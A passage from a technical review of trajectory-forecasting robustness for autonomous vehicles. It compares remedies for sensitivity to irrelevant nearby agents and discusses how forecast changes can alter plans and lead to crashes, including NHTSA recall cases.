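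Random deletion also removes agents that affect how the car moves. Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk in 1,000 recordings and stops for a pedestrian in 200 of them. If training deletes a tenth of the pedestrians, the crosswalk appears empty in 820 recordings, and the car still stops in 20 of those. The network learns to give a stop at an empty crosswalk a probability of about 2%. That is sensible if the sensors miss a tenth of all pedestrians, but otherwise it makes the forecasts slightly worse.

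Roelofs and colleagues therefore also tried deleting only static agents, which are less likely to be causal, and in a separate experiment, only agents that the labellers had not marked as causal. The table shows the results on the test that removes all non-causal agents.

| MultiPath++ version | Agents deleted in training | minADE, unaltered scenes | Abs(Δ) | Relative Abs(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
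| All agents | none | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| All agents | random context agents | 0.948 m | 0.209 m | 22.0% |
| All agents | static context agents | 0.819 m | 0.183 m | 22.3% |
| Extra labelled scenes | none | 0.395 m | 0.150 m | 38.0% |
| Extra labelled scenes | labelled non-causal agents | 0.373 m | 0.138 m | 37.0% |

Random deletion cut Abs(Δ) by 8% but made the model 5% less accurate. Deleting static agents worked better, cutting Abs(Δ) by 19% and making the model 9% more accurate. The relative figures don't show this advantage because they divide by the model's error, which random deletion raised and static deletion lowered.

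Using the human labels helped surprisingly little. Abs(Δ) fell by 8% and the error by 6%, so their ratio barely changed. One reason may be that the labels cover only validation scenes, so Roelofs and colleagues could alter about 30,000 scenes but not the much larger training set.

The deletion rate may matter too. In a scene with 35 non-causal agents, a rate of 0.1 removes three or four of them, while the test removes all 35. The network therefore never trains on scenes as empty as the ones in the test. Liu and colleagues' objection to group deletions would apply to a much higher rate, and training could then teach the wrong path.

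### More training data

Roelofs and colleagues also trained the all-agents version of MultiPath++ on random parts of the Waymo training set, averaging the results from three samples for each size below 100%.

| Share of training data | minADE, unaltered scenes | Abs(Δ) | Relative Abs(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 m | 0.448 m | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 m | 0.386 m | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 m | 0.266 m | 28.0% |
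| 80% | 0.901 m | 0.236 m | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |

Unlike random deletion, training on ten times as much data improved both measures, halving Abs(Δ) and cutting the error by about a quarter. But the gains slowed as the dataset grew. Going from half the data to all of it cut Abs(Δ) by only 15%. At that rate, halving it again would take almost 20 times the full training set, so collecting more scenes of the same kind is an inefficient way to reduce the remaining sensitivity.

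### Filtering neighbours with an information bottleneck

Jost and colleagues added a filter inside the network instead of changing the training scenes. The filter sits between the stage that encodes the surrounding agents and the stage that combines them with the target and the map. It requires no causal labels.

Let C be the encoded neighbours, H the target's encoded history, Y the target's future path, and Z the summary of the neighbours that the filter passes on. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A good summary says a lot about Y that the target's own history doesn't, which means that $I(Z;Y\mid H)$ is large. Maximising this alone would filter nothing, because a complete copy of C is always at least as informative as a shorter summary. The conditional information bottleneck therefore adds a charge, β, for each bit that the summary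 keeps about the neighbours:

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta\, I(C;Z\mid H)-I(Z;Y\mid H)$$

Networks can't compute these quantities exactly, so the ordinary forecasting loss usually replaces the usefulness term. To approximate the penalty term, a common method adds noise to the summary and penalises the difference between the summary's distribution and a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the neighbours.

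Suppose a driver's past motion makes stopping and going equally likely, and whether a pedestrian is crossing determines which the driver does. With β = 0.1, keeping that one bit adds a penalty of 0.1 but removes one bit of uncertainty, so the filter should keep it. The exact position of a parked car might take five bits, which would add a penalty of 0.5 without improving the prediction, so the filter should discard them. Now suppose a car in the next lane is braking for the same untracked obstruction as the driver. If knowing this removes 0.6 bits of uncertainty, the filter should keep that bit too, even though the car doesn't influence the driver, because the objective selects agents that are useful for prediction, whether or not they are causal.

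β also determines how much the model listens to its neighbours at all. The summary can't reveal more about the future than it contains about the neighbours, so in the ideal objective no bit can earn more than 1. Once β reaches 1, a summary that contains nothing is optimal. Jost and colleagues searched for β between 0.01 and 100, although the scaling of the losses in a real network means that their values don't correspond directly to this threshold.

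The table shows how the filter affects five predictors. The column for the benefit of neighbours gives the error without any context agents minus the error with all of them. For MTR and EDA, this column covers only scenes with at most 24 agents.

| Model | minADE, before → after | Benefit of neighbours, before → after | Sensitivity test | Relative Abs(Δ), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 → 1.042 m | 0.063 → 0.067 m | stronger noise | 1.48% → 1.33% |
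| LAformer | 0.948 → 0.985 m | 0.076 → 0.047 m | stronger noise | 2.06% → 0.71% |
| MTR | 0.673 → 0.664 m | 0.193 → 0.172 m | non-causal deletion | 12.7% → 11.6% |
| EDA | 0.654 → 0.640 m | 0.168 → 0.171 m | non-causal deletion | 17.0% → 14.8% |
| BeTop | 0.988 → 1.018 m | 0.233 → 0.223 m | none reported | none reported |

The filter made QEANet, MTR and EDA 1–2% more accurate, and LAformer and BeTop 3–4% less accurate. BeTop's miss rate also rose from 29.8% to 31.8%, though some of this could be chance because there were only three training runs. LAformer improved on one score, negative log-likelihood. Jost and colleagues suggest that LAformer gained little because its design concentrates on filtering lanes and makes less use of other agents.

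LAformer also had by far the largest fall in sensitivity, about two thirds. Its error rose by 3.7 cm with neighbours in the input but by only 0.8 cm without them, so the filter seems to have removed useful information about the neighbours. At least part of the fall in sensitivity probably comes from the model relying less on them.

In Jost and colleagues' results, the benefit of neighbours grew by 3 mm for EDA and shrank by 2 cm for MTR. They write that it grew for both, which they take as a sign of more selective use. The shrinkage for MTR may be noise, because its error without neighbours varied by 8.5 cm between training runs, but it is not evidence of better selection.

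### Gating attention in CRiTIC

Ahmadi and colleagues make the choice of agents explicit. Their model, CRiTIC, contains a causal discovery network that gives every pair of agents a gate between 0 and 1, meant to show whether one influences the other. If Φ holds the attention weights, V the vectors being averaged, A the gates and N random noise, gated attention computes

$$(\Phi\odot A)\,V+\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi\odot(1-A)\bigr)\,N$$

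During training, an agent behind a closed gate contributes noise, so attending to it doesn't improve the forecast. At inference, α is zero and the agent contributes nothing. Another loss pushes the average gate value towards a low preset target, because the network could otherwise leave every gate open. In an auxiliary task, the network reconstructs hidden parts of some agents' tracks from the agents linked to them.

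The forecast still depends partly on an agent whose gate is closed. In this formula, a blocked agent still receives attention weight. If it receives 20% of the total, deleting it increases the weight of every other agent by a quarter. The causal discovery network also compares agents with one another, so a deletion can change the remaining gates.

Users can adjust the share of open links after training by moving a threshold. The table compares two settings with MTR, the model Ahmadi and colleagues used as the basis for the forecasting part of CRiTIC. They trained the all-agents models on only 20% of the data.

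| Model | Target agents in training | minADE, unaltered scenes | minADE, non-causal agents deleted | Abs(Δ) | Relative Abs(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | AV only | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 0.073 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links | AV only | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 0.058 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links | AV only | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 0.039 m | 9.9% |
| MTR | all agents | 0.384 m | 0.407 m | 0.075 m | 19.5% |
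| CRiTIC, 20% of links | all agents | 0.395 m | 0.413 m | 0.061 m | 15.4% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links | all agents | 0.426 m | 0.441 m | 0.040 m | 9.4% |

Ahmadi and colleagues say that robustness improves by up to 54% without a significant loss of accuracy. But the 54% comes from the AV-only model that keeps 4% of links, and its error is 15% higher than MTR's. MTR is also more accurate than every version of CRiTIC after the deletion, where CRiTIC should have the advantage. On the ordinary Waymo benchmark, CRiTIC matches MTR, with errors of 0.603 and 0.605 m, but Ahmadi and colleagues don't say what share of links that version keeps.

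The 4% setting also looks too strict. Labellers marked 13% of agents as causal, so if the AV's links are as sparse as the average, the model can keep fewer than a third of the agents that people thought mattered. The gates match the labels better than chance, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.373, compared with roughly 0.13 (the share of causal agents) for random gates. Perfect agreement would score 1, so many gates still disagree with the labels.

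An ablation, in which Ahmadi and colleagues removed parts of their model, gives a fairer estimate of what the gates achieve. Adding the causal discovery network reduced relative Abs(Δ) from 23.6% to 15.4% and raised minADE from 0.385 m to 0.395 m. Sensitivity therefore fell by about a third while the error rose by under 3%, a much better trade-off than in the 4% setting. Some of the improvement remained when all the gates were open, so training with gates seems to change how the rest of the network uses information about neighbouring vehicles.

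They also used the INTERACTION dataset to test whether CRiTIC generalizes better to unfamiliar locations and driving scenarios. CRiTIC's average error was 0.20 m higher in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones, while MTR's was 0.28 m higher. More than half of this 0.08 m difference between the models arose because CRiTIC was less accurate in familiar scenes (0.19 m against 0.14 m). In unfamiliar scenes, it was only slightly more accurate than MTR (0.39 m against 0.42 m).

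### Separating features in CaDeT

CRiTIC sorts agents. Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024), in *CaDeT*, sort features instead, aiming to separate causal patterns in the scene from spurious ones. Their attention layer computes one score for each neighbouring element and uses it twice:

$$\alpha_C=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \alpha_S=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{-q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

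An element with a high weight in the causal summary therefore gets a low weight in the spurious one. If three elements have scaled scores of 2, 0 and −1, their causal weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and their spurious weights are about 4%, 26% and 71%.

During training, CaDeT repeatedly alters the spurious summary and measures how much the forecasting loss varies. It alters the summary's mean and spread by amounts that depend on how much these vary within a batch of training scenes, which is meant to keep the changes realistic. The full training loss is

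$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overall}}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{i}\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{hol}}\mid \text{spurious summary } i\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss using only the causal summary and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hol}}$ the loss when the model also receives an altered spurious one. A model can keep the variance low by not depending on the spurious summary. In use, it forecasts from the causal summary alone.

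The weakness is that the "causal" summary isn't restricted to causal information. As with the bottleneck, the model keeps whatever is useful for forecasting. Parked cars that reliably mark the kerb improve the forecast in training, so they can receive high scores and remain in the summary.

CaDeT's published results are nevertheless the best of any remedy here. For a version trained only on the AV, deleting non-causal agents raised the mean error from 0.253 to 0.254 m, with an Abs(Δ) of 0.026 m. SceneTransformer was about as accurate before the deletion, at 0.250 m, but had an Abs(Δ) of 0.067 m. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues halved CaDeT's training data, its Abs(Δ) rose only to 0.042 m, but nearly all of that change was a loss of accuracy, as the deletion raised the mean error from 0.298 to 0.336 m.

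Some of the comparisons are less reliable. The figures for MTR trained on all agents are identical to those Ahmadi and colleagues give for an MTR trained on a fifth of the data, so CaDeT may have been trained on five times as much data. CaDeT also had a lower mAP than MTR on the Waymo test set (0.390 against 0.412), which suggests that it assigns worse probabilities to its predicted trajectories, even though they are closer to the real ones.

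The figures from a separate test with adversarial tracks can't all be right. CaDeT's mean error rises by 0.140 m, from 0.701 to 0.841 m, but the reported average absolute change, Abs(Δ), is only 0.087 m. The average absolute change can't be smaller than the change in the average. Several other rows have the same problem. The deletion results don't, but these inconsistencies would make an independent replication more useful than usual.

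### Training on known causal effects

Liu and colleagues use the simulator to tell the model how much each agent matters. They encode a scene with all its agents and again without agent i, and turn the two encodings into vectors $p_\varnothing$ and $p_i$. The distance between them is

$$d_i=1-\frac{p_\varnothing\cdot p_i}{\lVert p_\varnothing\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

Removing an agent with a large causal effect should change the encoding more than removing one with a small effect. The contrastive loss needs only a yes-or-no label for each agent. It compares the distance for one causal agent, $d^+$, with the distances for non-causal agents, $d_k$:

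$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{e^{d^+/\tau}}{e^{d^+/\tau}+\sum_k e^{d_k/\tau}}$$

Here τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in distance. This loss treats a pedestrian who shifts the target's path by 5 m the same as one who shifts it by 0.2 m. The ranking loss uses the sizes. For two agents where i has the smaller causal effect and j the larger, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}}=\max(0,\ d_i-d_j+m)$$

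with a small margin m of 0.001. If the weaker agent has a distance of 0.10 and the stronger one 0.04, the loss is 0.061, and training pushes the distances apart until their order is right.

Both losses penalise a model that ignores all other agents. All its distances would be zero, so the contrastive loss with three non-causal agents would be log 4, or about 1.39, and the ranking loss would be m for every pair. The ranking penalty is tiny, though, and concerns only the order of the distances, so a model could avoid it and still react too weakly to every agent.

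In simulation, the ranking loss reduced AutoBots' causal errors for both small and large effects. It did better than the contrastive loss and than deleting non-causal agents during training. It also generally gave the lowest forecasting error in more crowded scenes and in a narrow street, neither of which appeared in training.

The causal effects in real recordings are unknown, so Liu and colleagues train one encoder both to forecast real trajectories and to rank agents in simulated scenes. The total loss is the forecasting loss plus a weighted ranking loss. The table gives AutoBots' average error on ETH-UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings, for three amounts of real training data.

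| Training | 25% of real data | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.539 m | 0.525 m | 0.517 m |
| With simulated trajectories | 0.542 m | 0.523 m | 0.507 m |
| The same, deleting non-causal agents | 0.539 m | 0.523 m | 0.508 m |
| With the contrastive loss | 0.532 m | 0.520 m | 0.509 m |
| With the ranking loss | 0.516 m | 0.499 m | 0.494 m |

Training with the ranking loss on a quarter of the real data gave the same accuracy as training without it on all the data. Deleting non-causal agents gave almost no improvement over training on the simulated trajectories alone. On basketball recordings, the ranking loss lowered the error from 0.562 to 0.544 m. On JRDB, a dataset of people recorded by a mobile robot, it lowered the error of another model from 0.379 to 0.342 m.

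These gains are in accuracy on real data and don't measure causal awareness directly. The ranking task might help mainly by giving the model more training in encoding interactions. Training on the same simulated scenes with the causal effects shuffled between agents would test this. The recordings are of pedestrians and basketball players, so the method still needs to be tested on vehicles, ideally with a traffic simulator instead of ORCA.

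### Better selection or general indifference

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) score quality and stability separately in *ControlledShifts* because a predictor with little accuracy to lose can look stable. In one test, they set aside the 15% of Waymo scenes with the most non-causal agents, trained on the rest, and deleted all the non-causal agents from the scenes they had set aside. Quality compares a model's errors with those of a naive predictor that receives neither the map nor the neighbours. Stability compares them with the same design's errors under an ordinary random split. Higher scores are better for both.

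| Model | Quality | Stability | Rise in minADE from ordinary to altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive predictor | 1.000 | 0.954 | 6% |
| AutoBots | 2.463 | 0.824 | 30% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.852 | 0.915 | 35% |
| Wayformer | 3.103 | 0.917 | 23% |
| MTR, reduced size | 2.512 | 0.991 | 24% |

The naive predictor is the second most stable of the five and by far the least accurate. It never receives neighbours as input, so deleting them can't affect it, yet its error still rose by 6%. The scenes that Navarro and colleagues set aside must therefore be harder in other ways, which also accounts for part of the rise for the other models. Roelofs and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting agents from the same scenes and comparing the results before and after.

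A forecast quality score can't show whether a model responds to the right neighbours, because much of the quality may come from the map. If the model became better at selecting neighbours, its forecast would change less when non-causal agents were removed, while its response to causal agents would stay the same or move closer to the true effect. A remedy that only scaled down every neighbour's influence by a fifth would instead reduce both responses by about a fifth.

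Of these groups, only Jost and colleagues report how a remedy affects the response to deleting both causal and non-causal agents on Waymo data. With the filter, the relative Abs(Δ) after the deletion of causal agents fell from 61.7% to 58.1% for MTR and from 72.7% to 65.6% for EDA. The ratio of the causal to the non-causal response barely changed, from 4.9 to 5.0 for MTR and from 4.3 to 4.4 for EDA. This looks much more like a weaker response to all neighbours than better selection among them, and Jost and colleagues themselves conclude that the filter doesn't improve the models' ability to tell causal agents from non-causal ones.

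A weaker response to causal agents could still be an improvement if the original response was excessive or misdirected. The evidence for this is stronger for EDA, which became more accurate and benefited from its neighbours as much as before, so the reactions it lost were probably not useful. For MTR, the causal agents that helped in all five training runs became more helpful on average, but neither their number nor the overall benefit of neighbours increased. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, models usually underestimated causal effects, so a weaker response shouldn't be assumed to be an improvement. Because deleting a causal agent can leave the recorded path out of date, Abs(Δ) alone can't show whether either model's response improved.

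Ahmadi and colleagues note that a model with every link closed would score 100% on their robustness measure, and recommend choosing the share of open links through a safety analysis. But neither they nor Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report the effect of removing causal agents, and Roelofs and colleagues don't report it for the models they trained with deletions. The Waymo labels already allow this test, but a simulator would still be needed to check whether the remaining response is the right size.

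## When a changed forecast leads to an unsafe plan

A forecast that changes for no good reason is dangerous only if it makes the car drive worse. Roelofs and colleagues warn of serious consequences for cars that rely on learned forecasts without other safeguards, but their tests end with the forecast. For a crash to follow, five claims have to hold:

1. Input changes like those in the tests happen on the road.
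2. They alter the forecasts of road users that the planner has to take into account.
3. The altered forecast changes the car's plan.
4. The new plan is less safe than the old one.
5. Neither replanning nor a fallback system corrects the plan in time.

Each step filters out some cases, so the crash rate is a product:

$$\text{crashes per hour}=r\cdot p_{\text{forecast}}\cdot p_{\text{plan}}\cdot p_{\text{worse}}\cdot p_{\text{uncorrected}}$$

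Here r is the number of input changes per hour, and each p is the share of the remaining cases that lead to the next step. Suppose, as an invented example, that the perception system loses or misplaces a vehicle once a minute. If 5% of these errors alter a forecast that matters, 10% of those alter the plan, 10% of the new plans are less safe and 1% of those go uncorrected, the car crashes for this reason about once every 3,300 hours. But if all five figures are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of more than 200. Published studies measure only one or two of these figures at a time, on different systems, so they can't yet be used to calculate a crash rate.

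### The AV's own path and the paths of others

The main CausalAgents test removes every irrelevant vehicle and keeps every relevant one. Real perception systems miss many vehicles, but none misses them in this pattern. The milder test changed the forecasts much less.

A more serious limit is that Roelofs and colleagues scored only forecasts of the AV's own recorded path. A planner needs forecasts of the other vehicles, and neither the deletion results nor the causal labels cover those.

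Forecasts of other vehicles could be more sensitive to changes in context agents than forecasts of the AV. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* that the AV is easier for Waymo's models to forecast than other vehicles, because its track has no perception noise. A model with a poorer record of the target's motion may depend more on context agents. This is a guess, and testing it would require a simulator or labels for what influences other drivers.

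The CausalAgents results apply more directly to cars in which one network both forecasts and plans. Baniodeh and colleagues built such a planner by briefly retraining their forecasting models to output only the AV's path, with the intended route as an extra input. In such a car, the forecast of the AV's path is also the plan, so an unstable forecast makes the plan unstable. The route should prevent some of the errors in the deletion tests, such as SceneTransformer's missed right turn, because it specifies where to turn. It would do less to prevent needless slowing, because it doesn't specify the car's speed.

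In a car with a separate predictor and planner, most altered forecasts would be harmless. Labellers marked only 13% of agents as causal, so if deletions affected all forecasts equally, about seven in eight altered forecasts would be for road users that the driver didn't have to respond to. Deletions also rarely changed the error by more than a metre in the tests. The danger is a large change in the forecast for a vehicle that the driver does have to respond to, and the CausalAgents data can't show how common that is.

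### How a small change in probability can reverse a plan

Suppose a car is driving slightly ahead of the AV in the next lane. The predictor gives a probability of 0.60 that it keeps its speed, 0.30 that it slows down in its lane and 0.10 that it cuts in front of the AV. If it cuts in, the AV will hit it unless the AV has already braked. The planner counts a collision as a cost of 1,000 and hard braking as a cost of 50, which covers discomfort, delay and the risk from behind. It brakes when

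$$p_{\text{cut-in}}\times C_{\text{collision}} > C_{\text{brake}}$$

With these costs, it brakes whenever the probability of a cut-in is above 50/1,000, or 0.05.

| Probability of a cut-in | Expected cost of a collision | Cost of braking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 50 | brake |
| 0.02 | 20 | 50 | keep speed |

Now suppose that deleting a parked van from the input lowers the probability that the other car cuts in from 0.10 to 0.02 and raises the probability that it keeps its speed by the same amount. The planner's decision reverses, but the three predicted trajectories stay the same, so minADE does not change, whichever path the other car takes.

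The forecast error can also rise without changing the AV's plan. If the deletion moves the slowing trajectory by 6 m and the driver does slow down, minADE may rise by several metres. But the probability of a cut-in is still 0.10, so the AV brakes exactly as before.

A changed plan, like a changed forecast, does not prove harm, because whether the reversed decision is less safe depends on how often drivers really cut in. If 10% of drivers cut in here, keeping speed has an average penalty of 100, compared with 50 for braking. If only 2% do, the AV was braking needlessly in the original scene, and the deletion improved its plan.

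The threshold also depends on the surrounding traffic. If another car is following closely, braking might carry a penalty of 150 instead of 50, which raises the threshold to 0.15. The AV then keeps its speed under either forecast. This kind of planner is sensitive to forecast changes only when a probability is close to the current threshold, so a predictor's average sensitivity is a poor guide to how often plans will change.

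### Scoring forecasts by their effect on the plan

Planning-aware metrics try to count only the forecasting errors that matter to the planner. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, describe several. Planning KL Divergence (PKL), which its designers intended for object detectors, compares the plan made from a system's output with the plan made from the true scene. If P and Q are the probabilities that a planner gives to each action a in the two cases, the KL divergence is

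$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The same comparison works for a deletion test, where P is the plan before the deletion and Q is the plan after it. If the probability of braking falls from 90% to 20%, the divergence is 1.15. If it falls only to 85%, the divergence is 0.01, no matter how far the predicted trajectories move.

Another metric, CAPO, weights each agent's forecasting error by how strongly the AV reacts to that agent, and estimates this reaction from a network's attention. The estimate could be wrong in the cases discussed here, because if the network assigns attention to an irrelevant parked car, CAPO will give more weight to errors in that car's forecast. A third method, Task-Informed prediction, takes a set of candidate plans from the planner and adds a training loss for each, so that the predictor learns to be accurate where its forecasts affect the choice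 between plans.

Unlike PKL, regret distinguishes a change that makes a plan safer from one that makes it more dangerous. Regret is the expected cost of the chosen plan minus that of the best available plan, with both calculated from the correct probabilities. In the cut-in example, the deletion raises regret from 0 to 50 if the correct probability is 0.10, but lowers it from 30 to 0 if the correct probability is 0.02. Recordings don't contain the correct probability, but a simulator with realistic, varied drivers could estimate it by running the same scene many times.

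### Deleting vehicles while a policy drives

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a closed-loop deletion test, in which model outputs controlled a simulated car. They randomly removed a share of the other vehicles from 10,000 Waymo validation scenes. When no other vehicles were left, the simulated car left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal.

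This experiment avoids the main objection to the CausalAgents deletions, because the vehicles really were absent from the simulated world. Any correct path would have stayed on the road, and an empty road should be easier to drive on. The result is therefore good evidence that other vehicles can affect a learned driver in ways unrelated to avoiding them.

The test is weaker evidence about self-driving cars in service. It covered learned policies that turn the scene directly into driving actions, without a separate predictor and planner. The policies were also small. The two that Jeon and colleagues trained themselves had 1.2 to 1.4 million parameters. One learned by copying recorded drivers, and the other by trial and error in simulation. Even with all the traffic present, the copying policy trained on the largest dataset left the road in 6.5% of validation scenes and hit a vehicle in 7.3%.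 The trial-and-error policy left the road in 3.4% and hit a vehicle in 2.3%.

The policies also performed worse when every other vehicle was removed, though a perception system that misses a few cars doesn't produce such an empty scene. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the policies struggled because the Waymo data contain few scenes with a single car, and the drop shrank with more training data. This supports the earlier explanation that models perform poorly in scenes emptier than those in training.

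### Changing a prediction inside the model

Jeon and colleagues also tested whether changing a prediction changes the plan. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity from a network's internal activity. One probe decoded where a neighbouring vehicle would be one to four seconds later, and another decoded where the AV would be. They then altered the network's internal representation of the neighbour to match a different future position and checked whether the AV's decoded plan changed sensibly.

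In some cases, they gave the neighbour a new predicted path, such as one that crossed the AV's, and in others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The third policy in the table, SMART, is a predictor that forecasts many agents together.

| Policy | New path for a neighbour | Wrong prediction corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies recorded drivers | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
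| Learns by trial and error | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

Because these results come from deliberate interventions, they support the claim that a changed forecast can change a plan more strongly than a correlation would. But the decoded plans never controlled a car, so the table doesn't show that any of the changes made driving safer. The probes also divide the road into squares 12.5 m wide, so a plan that held the AV back by a few metres could stay in the same square and count as unchanged.

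The interventions were also larger and more targeted than most real errors, because Jeon and colleagues chose a neighbour that should matter and changed its predicted path. Deleting a distant parked car would usually affect the plan less. Any large change to a network's internal activity might also disturb its plan. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples with random target positions, which sometimes left the plan unchanged and sometimes corrupted it, but they don't report how often random changes had an effect.

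Across the three models, the AV should have slowed down in 30 cases, and its plan did so in 21. In the other nine, the plan didn't slow the AV even though the network's prediction made slowing necessary, so a more stable forecast alone would not have been enough.

### Accuracy on recordings and driving in simulation

Tran and colleagues found that the link between forecast accuracy and driving performance can be weak, so the small loss of accuracy in the deletion tests may not mean a small loss of safety. They drove a simulated car through 50 scenarios with each of eight predictors, which ranged from one that assumes constant velocity to neural networks that use a map. They used a simple planner, RVO, which avoids collisions with the predicted paths, and a more complex one, DESPOT, which plans under uncertainty and allows for the reactions of other road users. They scored driving on safety,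 speed and comfort, weighted equally, and measured safety by how little time the car spent within 1 m of anyone else.

The table shows the correlation between forecasting error and driving score. The values follow from the changes in correlation that Tran and colleagues report, assuming they measured the gap between the correlation and −1, at which lower error always goes with better driving.

| Forecasting error | RVO planner | DESPOT planner |
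|---|---|---|
| Average error on recorded scenes | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| The same, only for agents that may affect the AV's plan | −0.17 | +0.45 |
| Best of several forecasts (minADE) on recorded scenes | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| Average error while driving in the simulator | −0.77 | −0.51 |

Counting only the relevant agents, as planning-aware metrics try to do, helped a little, but measuring the error while the predictor was in use helped much more. Tran and colleagues attribute this to a "dynamics gap". The AV's path is fixed in a recording, but in the simulator a different forecast changes how the AV drives. Other road users respond, and the predictor then has to forecast situations that the recording doesn't contain.

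With only eight predictors, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the −0.77 is. The positive values for DESPOT, which would mean that worse forecasts lead to better driving, are probably due to chance.

The predictors' computing speed also mattered. When the DESPOT planner had to run in real time, the constant-velocity predictor scored 0.753 and the neural network LaneGCN scored 0.637. LaneGCN left the planner less time to search because it took 24 milliseconds per forecast instead of one. With 30 times as much computing time, the scores were much closer, at 0.761 and 0.742.

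Those runs also give a rough idea of how much a planner's performance suffers when its predictor ignores surrounding agents. Two of the predictors, an LSTM network and a nearest-neighbour method, were each run with and without information about these agents. With the extra computing time, both scored slightly higher without that information, the LSTM at 0.766 against 0.733 and the nearest-neighbour method at 0.692 against 0.677. The differences may be noise, and DESPOT itself allows for interactions, which could make up for what the predictor leaves out. Still, we can't assume that a predictor's response to surrounding agents always affects the driving.

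Tran and colleagues also measured how much each predictor's forecasts changed from one frame to the next, and found that this correlated only weakly with driving performance for both planners. Of their results, this is the closest to the instability in the deletion tests, and it suggests that planners can tolerate a fair amount of such instability. But a missing vehicle can distort the forecast for many frames in a row, which frame-to-frame changes don't capture.

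Baniodeh and colleagues are more optimistic, and suggest that a model's forecasting accuracy on recordings can be a good proxy for how well it drives. They trained models of one design at different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving, turned them into planners and ran each in 30-second simulations. Some of the simulated road users replayed their recorded motion, and others could react. Models whose original training used more computing power had lower forecasting errors and failed less often in simulation.

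They point out that earlier studies compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives, any of which could affect driving independently of accuracy. Their study changed only the scale, so the two results are compatible. Within one family of models, a larger and more accurate model probably leads to better driving, but a less accurate model of another design may do even better, especially if it makes predictions faster.

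Some of the failures that Baniodeh and colleagues counted were safe. A run failed if the AV caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so a car that waited too long at a junction could fail without endangering anyone. The study also can't show whether lower sensitivity to deletions helped prevent failures. More training data made MultiPath++ both more accurate and less sensitive to deletions, so larger models may have driven better for either reason. A direct test would compare two predictors with the same accuracy but different sensitivity, using the same planner.

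### How long an error lasts

An autonomous car replans many times a second, so a brief error has little time to cause harm. The planner that Baniodeh and colleagues tested follows each plan for 0.1 seconds before making a new one. If another vehicle disappears from the input for one step and the car brakes at 6 m/s² in response, it slows by 0.6 m/s before the next plan can correct the mistake.

A forecast error that lasts too long can make a collision unavoidable. Suppose the AV is travelling at 15 m/s and a vehicle stopped 30 m ahead is forecast to drive on. Braking at 6 m/s², the AV needs 18.75 m to stop. If the forecast is corrected after 0.5 seconds, 22.5 m remain and the AV stops in time. If the correction takes 1.5 seconds, only 7.5 m remain and the AV hits the vehicle at 11.6 m/s.

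Vehicles stay undetected for longer than that when something hides them, so some of the errors that deletion imitates could last long enough to matter. We can learn little about this from the deletion tests, because they remove a vehicle from the whole history and evaluate one forecast.

The probes of Jeon and colleagues offer some evidence that, in simulated runs that ended in a collision, the policies' internal signal for a vehicle close to the AV became strong mainly in the last second. The signal was weak and spread out one, two and three seconds earlier. In the example above, an AV that starts braking one second before impact still hits the stopped vehicle at 6.7 m/s.

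However, the analysis covers only runs in which the policy failed, so it excludes any runs in which the policy responded earlier and avoided a crash. The late signal therefore describes these collisions and isn't evidence that the policies usually respond late. The signal is also weak, since the probe for the policy that copies drivers had an F1 score below 10%.

Good planners seem to stay safe despite many forecasting errors. In Tran and colleagues' tests, the DESPOT planner rarely collided with anyone, even when its predictor was very crude, which is partly why they counted near approaches instead of crashes. In Cao and colleagues' tests with misleading tracks, replanning reduced simulated crashes but did not eliminate them.

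A separate fallback can help if it doesn't depend on the same forecast. For example, it could brake whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead is too short for the current speed, whatever that vehicle is expected to do. A fallback that uses predicted paths may repeat the planner's mistake or make a new one, as one of Cruise's crashes illustrates.

### Crashes that companies linked to a wrong forecast

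Four recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, link collisions to a wrong prediction of another road user's motion. Three came from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and one from Waymo. They show that such errors can lead to collisions on real roads despite replanning and fallbacks.

In two of these cases, the AV failed to slow down enough. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The AV had first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus pulled out. The bus then slowed. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the AV braked too late.

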